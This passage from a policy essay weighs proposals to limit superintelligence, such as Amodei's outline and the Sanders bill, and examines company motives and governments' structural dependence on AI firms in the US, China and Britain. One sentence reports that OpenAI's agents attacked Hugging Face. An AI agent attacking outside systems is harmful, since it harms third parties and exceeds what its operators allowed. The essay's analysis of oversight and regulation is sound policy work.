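| OpenAI's principles | How far AI exceeds people, with limits that rise | Not specified | Yes, within the current limit |
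| Meta's position | The share of computing power spent on self-improvement | Each company | Yes |

Amodei's outline comes closest to a pledge, because it would create the power that governments lack. If the agency set a threshold just short of superintelligence and required proof that people could control any system beyond it, the outline would work as a conditional ban. But the agency could also set a standard that a determined company would meet in a year, and a future president could replace the officials who set it. The public would have no say, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support before development resumes.

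A government could therefore pass something like Amodei's law and promise to use it in a certain way, for example by not approving any system above a stated threshold until Parliament or Congress had voted. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has asked for such a promise.

### Too little or too much

Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want their ban instead. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding toward a cliff and said that easing off the accelerator is not enough. The same report quotes Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. The arithmetic above supports his view as long as the agency keeps to waiting periods of 60 or 90 days.

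Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue more fundamentally that regulating models case by case cannot work, because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will become. They say companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the objection also applies to the charters in the Sanders bill, which a new department would have to grant or refuse on much the same evidence. The burden of proof is crucial when tests are unreliable, because most models will be stopped if developers must prove them safe, but very few if officials must prove them dangerous.

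Mowshowitz worries that a law requiring only model testing and risk reports would change little, because the major companies already do both. He also thinks companies could game the reports, and notes that, alongside its own policy, Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's law.

Others think Amodei wants far too much. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked an earlier version of the idea in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He pointed out that American regulators can take years to approve drugs and aircraft, and concluded that China would win. The proposed wait is 90 days, but the agency could extend it without limit, and Sacks has a fair point that regulators seldom suffer for being slow.

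Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That is a serious concern after the June order against Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department stopped two models without publishing its reasons. However, Amodei's outline does require a defined procedure.

Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American laboratories. The column cites a ranking in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI trails GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points, and a paper in which 33 researchers, mostly from leading Chinese institutions, set out a road map to recursive self-improvement. A small gap on one index does not show that the companies are equally close to superintelligence. But if Amodei's estimate of the American lead is too high, his waiting period would put the United States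 at a greater disadvantage than he allows.

### Why the companies are asking

One explanation is that the companies sincerely want a limit, but only one that also binds their rivals. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. Anthropic's behaviour also fits this explanation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Under the formula above, a 14-day wait would delay Anthropic by about a week if the new model doubled its research speed.

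Another is that established companies gain from rules they help to write. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of revenue from a company with $20 billion and half the revenue of one with $100 million. Hot Air reports that sample legislation from Anthropic would define frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, though today's leading models use about 10^27. The rules would therefore cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power that Anthropic's strongest competitors use, including models from much smaller companies. In July Anthropic was the only one of the three leading laboratories that did not sign an industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argued that the company wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

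Amodei's outline rejects both overriding state laws and shielding companies from lawsuits, which a company seeking protection through federal rules would normally want, so it does not look much like an attempt to capture the regulator. But his essay does not commit Anthropic to anything, and the company's lobbyists had offered Congress something weaker six weeks earlier. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico as reporting that the October draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), was not sure it was better than no bill.

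The third explanation is that Anthropic gains from the gesture. Its shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the essay, and had fallen below their initial price of $83. On the day of the essay they rose about 8%, to around $99. If the company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, as Hot Air reports, that day's rise added more than $100 billion to its value. The rise is weak evidence about motives, though, because investors may have been reacting to other news. Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day.

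Safety promises also help with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. The timing helps politically too, since Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). However, Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016, long before Anthropic had shares to sell. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but still objects to letting a company that is winning the race set its pace.

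These motives can coexist in one company or one person. The best evidence for telling them apart is what a company does when the rule it asked for conflicts with its interests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted some delay. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it may have had little choice. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says no incident caused this. It has also delayed internal use of one advanced model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, and is moving over 100 more staff to safety and security work.

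Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October, has not announced a similar delay. The delay therefore puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, which counts against the idea that it only wanted good publicity. But small-scale research continues, and one critic quoted by Hot Air suspected, without offering evidence, that Anthropic had missed its schedule. METR's researchers might be able to settle this by reporting whether the chips, data and staff were ready in November.

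Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI suggests a better test, in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. Bullock predicts that the company will go on opposing strong safety laws, but says he would love to be wrong. If Anthropic lobbied for such a bill, including the power to block its own training runs, it would be much harder to suspect that it wants only favourable rules. A company that wants a common limit should also keep to its delay if a rival overtakes it. Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again in January if its security and safety work are not good enough, and by then Google may well have released another model.

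## Why governments depend on the companies they would have to restrain

Anthropic and OpenAI say they would accept limits that also bind their rivals. Even if every frontier company sincerely accepted such limits and stopped lobbying, a government would still hesitate to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because it needs the companies' investment, tax revenue, jobs and products. Political scientists call the influence this gives companies structural power.

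### Influence without lobbying

The best-known account of why governments depend on business is *Politics and Markets* (1977), by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. Many of his colleagues treated business as one interest group among many, like churches or unions. Lindblom argued that these groups are not equal, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed. Business managers decide how much to invest and where. If they invest less, people lose jobs and ministers lose elections, so ministers avoid policies that might discourage investment.

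Lindblom took the idea further in a 1982 article. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that many reforms automatically trigger punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Nobody has to organise the punishment, because a manager who cancels a factory after a tax rise is only responding to lower expected profits.

In the enforcement condition set out earlier, structural power raises C, the government's cost of stopping a company. C is the same however much contact ministers have with AI executives, so limits on donations and lobbying would not change it.

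An obvious problem with the theory is that business often loses. Congress regulated CFCs and Europe regulates AI, despite objections from large companies. Culpepper (2017) makes this criticism of the older work in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, and treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies that differ between companies and between states. This approach suggests asking what a particular government would lose by stopping a particular company, and what the company would lose in a fight with the government.

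### AI's share of American growth

Official US statistics have no line for AI, so economists must choose which kinds of spending to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board economists, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. It estimates that this spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

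Imports explain much of the disagreement between estimates of AI's contribution to growth. If a company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, American investment rises by $1 million and so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution over the whole year at "basically zero". Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

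| Estimate | Period | Share of US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | No |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero | Yes |
| Federal Reserve Board economists | First quarter of 2026 | About 35% | Yes |
| ING, broad definition | Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | No |
| ING, narrow definition | Second quarter of 2026 | 36% | Yes |

A third is probably the best current figure, though Knightley concedes that it includes some ordinary office computers and software. The share also moves a lot from quarter to quarter. Investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But analysts cited by the Russian business daily Kommersant calculated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the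 same quarter. The economy still grew by 4.3% on the revised figures, helped by consumer and government spending.

A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce growth by less than a third. Much of the AI spending pays for running today's chatbots and coding tools, which a narrow ban would allow. Some of the money and labour would also move elsewhere. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is crowding out other investment, and points out that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. If data centre construction slowed, builders could take on some of that postponed work, though not immediately.

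Growth figures also measure the increase in spending, not its level. If companies spent as much next year as they did this year, AI investment would add nothing to growth but would not cause a recession. But an abrupt halt to construction would directly reduce output.

### Share prices and savings

The stock market is a more immediate constraint. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 AI-related companies, including eight utilities, that make up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, though he acknowledges that no such list is perfect. UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization* reports that the five largest technology companies alone account for 29%. Somebody with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 index fund therefore has about $29,000 in those five companies, and would lose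 nearly $10,000 if their shares fell by a third.

People spend more when they feel richer and less when they feel poorer, but economists disagree about how much. Knightley calculates that households have gained about $33 trillion in financial wealth since late 2022 and assumes that they have spent 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, or roughly $500 billion over three and a half years. An economist quoted by the Minneapolis Fed (2026) expects a larger effect, about 3 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth. If a ban reduced the value of households' shares by $10 trillion, the second estimate implies that spending would fall by about $300 billion a year, or roughly 0.9% of the American economy. On Knightley's assumption, it would fall by about $150 billion in total, spread over several years. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates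 that if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, economic growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower.

These costs are large for a president, though not ruinous. They would also fall mostly on the rich, since the top 20% of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth. But those households include many political donors, and almost anyone with a pension would notice the costs too.

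Something like Lindblom's automatic punishment may have happened in November. In the week of the midterm elections, technology shares in the S&P 500 had their biggest one-day fall in more than six years. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reported that investors feared Democratic victories would slow spending on data centres. The new Congress had not yet met. Technology shares had already been sliding for a month, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, according to AP, Donald Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, so he will presumably expect a serious ban to cause a bigger fall.

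### The government as customer and investor

Federal agencies increasingly use the companies' products. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research at the Energy Department's national laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part.

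The companies hardly need the money. The four Pentagon contracts are worth at most $800 million combined, less than 1% of what Meta alone expects to spend on capital projects this year. But the government would struggle to replace the models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

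Governments depend mostly on models that already exist, which a ban on superintelligence would not take away. This dependence matters more when officials want the next model. A general who believes a more capable system would find security flaws in an enemy's networks will see a ban as a loss to national security as well as to the company.

Governments have money in the industry too. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, and that December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A government that owns shares in AI suppliers, or takes a cut of their sales, loses money when it restricts their customers. US states also offer subsidies to attract data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors found that its sales tax exemption for data centres was worth $928 million to companies in the 2023 financial year.

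The same auditors estimated that a typical large data centre employs about 50 people full time once it opens. Lindblom had in mind the threat of mass unemployment, which AI companies cannot make very convincingly because they employ few people for their size. Many voters also fear that AI products will destroy jobs. Knightley cites a count in which employers blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total. So AI companies' structural power comes mainly from investment, share prices and government use of their products, and a politician could win votes by opposing them.

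### What the companies need from the state

Culpepper (2016) argues in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* that large American banks depend on the government as much as it depends on them, because they earn most of their money in the United States. During the bank rescues of October 2008, for example, the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept public capital, including JPMorgan, which said it did not need the money. In Britain, the government's money was declined by HSBC, which made most of its profits abroad and had less to fear from British regulators.

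The large frontier companies are more like JPMorgan. Their headquarters and most of their data centres are in the United States, and they need the government for:

- **Chips.** Washington decides which countries may buy the best ones, and its tariffs affect the price of imported servers.
- **Power and land.** New data centres need grid connections, planning permission and often new power stations. Local governments can refuse some of these.
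- **Staff.** Many of their researchers are foreigners who need visas.
- **Customers abroad.** The June order against Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can cut off foreign users within hours.

The companies also need investors to stay confident, so a stock market fall that frightens a president would also frighten a chief executive who needs to raise $30 billion. OpenAI is buying computing power faster than its revenue can pay for it. If investors believed that a ban was coming and that officials would enforce it, they would have less reason to fund a superintelligence project, and the company's expected gain from continuing, G, would shrink before any inspections began.

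A government might not use the power it has over companies that depend on it. Refusing visas or permits to the whole industry would damage the investment the government wants to protect, so the threat is most believable against one company at a time. The threat is suited to enforcing a ban against a few violators, but not to a conflict with every company at once.

A start-up that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., has almost no structural power, because its closure would barely affect the economy. Alphabet and Meta are hard to restrain because of their existing businesses, few of which need superintelligence. A government could therefore greatly reduce C by promising from the start that companies could go on selling existing models and building data centres for them. The Sanders bill would immediately pause advanced AI, threatening the companies' valuable businesses as well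 as the dangerous research.

### China

The Chinese government has far more direct control over its companies. Two days before trading was due to begin in November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, that of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator held 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Such stakes usually give the state a say over content and appointments. Communist Party branches operate inside most large private companies.

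DeepSeek is smaller and has no comparable public history of punishment, but press reports in 2025 described restrictions on foreign travel by some of its staff. That August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, since Beijing wanted a leading Chinese model more than it wanted to show that Chinese chips could train one.

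China's party-state can break any one company, but it still needs private companies to invest, which gives them a milder form of structural power. Officials changed their tone after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 and a weak economy, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping met entrepreneurs including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Chinese planners want AI agents and devices in use across most of the economy by 2027. The London consultancy Capital Economics considers AI a key driver of growth in both China and the United States.

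If Beijing promised that nobody in China would build superintelligence, it could probably enforce the promise at home faster than Washington could. It would not need the votes of 60 senators, and companies would not expect to defeat the ban in court. State-owned firms run the electricity grid and telephone networks. Chinese executives have also seen Jack Ma largely disappear from public life after criticising regulators.

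China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, a power-hungry use of computers, gives some idea of the limits of enforcement. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer but was back to about a fifth by January 2022, apparently because miners were operating in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, because it needs thousands of connected chips, whereas miners can spread small machines across many places. But local officials who want investment may still protect a large data centre, so Beijing would need inspectors who did not answer to them.

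Foreigners would have much more trouble checking. Americans learn about OpenAI from leaks, lawsuits, resignations, stock market filings and hostile journalists, most of which a Chinese company can avoid. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its local staff. Satellites can spot large data centres and power lines but can't show what the computers are doing. Outsiders can test the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish, but they learn nothing about unpublished ones this way.

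Close state control of companies also changes what other governments would need to check. In the United States, the main risk is that a company ignores a pledge that has no law behind it and the government lets it. In China, the party would be free to break the pledge itself by secretly ordering a company to continue, and the company could hardly refuse. China could make its pledge more believable by admitting foreign inspectors, though any government would be reluctant to do that. If China did direct a company to break the pledge, the rules on state responsibility would at least make it hard to deny responsibility for what the company did.

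### Countries without a frontier company

Britain has no frontier company of its own, since Google owns DeepMind. A British ban would therefore put little of the country's own industry at risk, and C would be low. But most superintelligence research would carry on elsewhere.

Britain relies on foreign AI models, and its government wants foreign investment. According to Ahmed, Luciana Berger wants research at the top of the national agenda so that Britain can keep "even a tiny stake in AI development". In September 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in Britain over four years. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a British data centre project, Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation. Energy may have been the main reason, but a minister considering a ban will remember that OpenAI also cited regulation. British users also depend on Washington, whose June order cut them off from Anthropic's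 newest models along with everybody else.

A British pledge could matter in three ways. First, it could affect foreign companies' laboratories in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its best researchers in London, so a ban on research in Britain would at least force Google to move or change a project.

Britain can also deny access to its market. In April 2023 its competition regulator blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, a deal between two American companies. Microsoft gave up cloud streaming rights across most of the world, and the regulator approved the revised deal that October. Superintelligence would be a harder case. The earlier example company had $20 billion in turnover. If it earned 4% of that in Britain, leaving would cost it $800 million a year, against the $14 billion it expected to gain by continuing. If a group of countries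 that provided 30% of its turnover all closed their markets, it would lose $6 billion a year, and its losses would exceed its gain within three years. The 20 countries whose leaders signed the September call, together with Britain, might be such a group.

The remaining way is by example, which is the hardest to predict. New Zealand, which had no nuclear weapons, refused entry to an American warship in 1985 because the United States would not say whether it carried any, and banned nuclear-armed ships by law in 1987. The United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. No nuclear power gave up its weapons as a result, but the law survived several changes of government, and an American warship visited again in 2016 on New Zealand's terms. A British ban might also last without changing American companies' plans. Its best chance of wider influence would be as a tested text for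 other legislators to copy.

### Whether companies could leave

Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, argue that a company's structural power depends on its ability to take its capital elsewhere, and that governments can limit that ability. European privacy regulators did this by extending their rules beyond Europe, so companies could not escape them by moving overseas. In accounting, companies used their influence over international standards to preserve more of their freedom to move.

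An AI company that wanted to leave the United States could transfer a model's weights over the internet in hours and register a new parent company in a few weeks, but moving its physical infrastructure would be slower. A campus that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and few places can offer that much spare power at short notice. Abu Dhabi is one candidate, since it announced a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners in May 2025, but that campus needs American chips, which require US export licences.

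American law can also reach staff and investors. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents, wherever they lived, from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and many stopped work within days. Since January 2025 Treasury rules have forbidden Americans to invest in certain Chinese AI companies, including those developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules also require American investors to stop foreign companies they control from making such investments. Congress could likewise forbid Americans to work on superintelligence, fund it or supply computing power for it anywhere in the world.

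A ban could also cover foreign subsidiaries if Congress wrote it that way. American courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly provides otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The US embargo on Cuba does cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. An explicit rule on subsidiaries would be harder to evade than the Sanders bill's export controls. Britain could write such a rule too, but it would have less to withhold because it has no leading maker of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train frontier models.

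China has similar power over companies that try to leave. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and at the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, including its compliance with Chinese export controls on technology.

A country that hosts a foreign company's subsidiary may resist orders from the company's home government. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of lorry trailers destined for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, which appointed an administrator to run the company and complete the sale. If Washington ordered Google to close a superintelligence project in London, a British government that wanted the project could similarly keep it running, using the chips already there.
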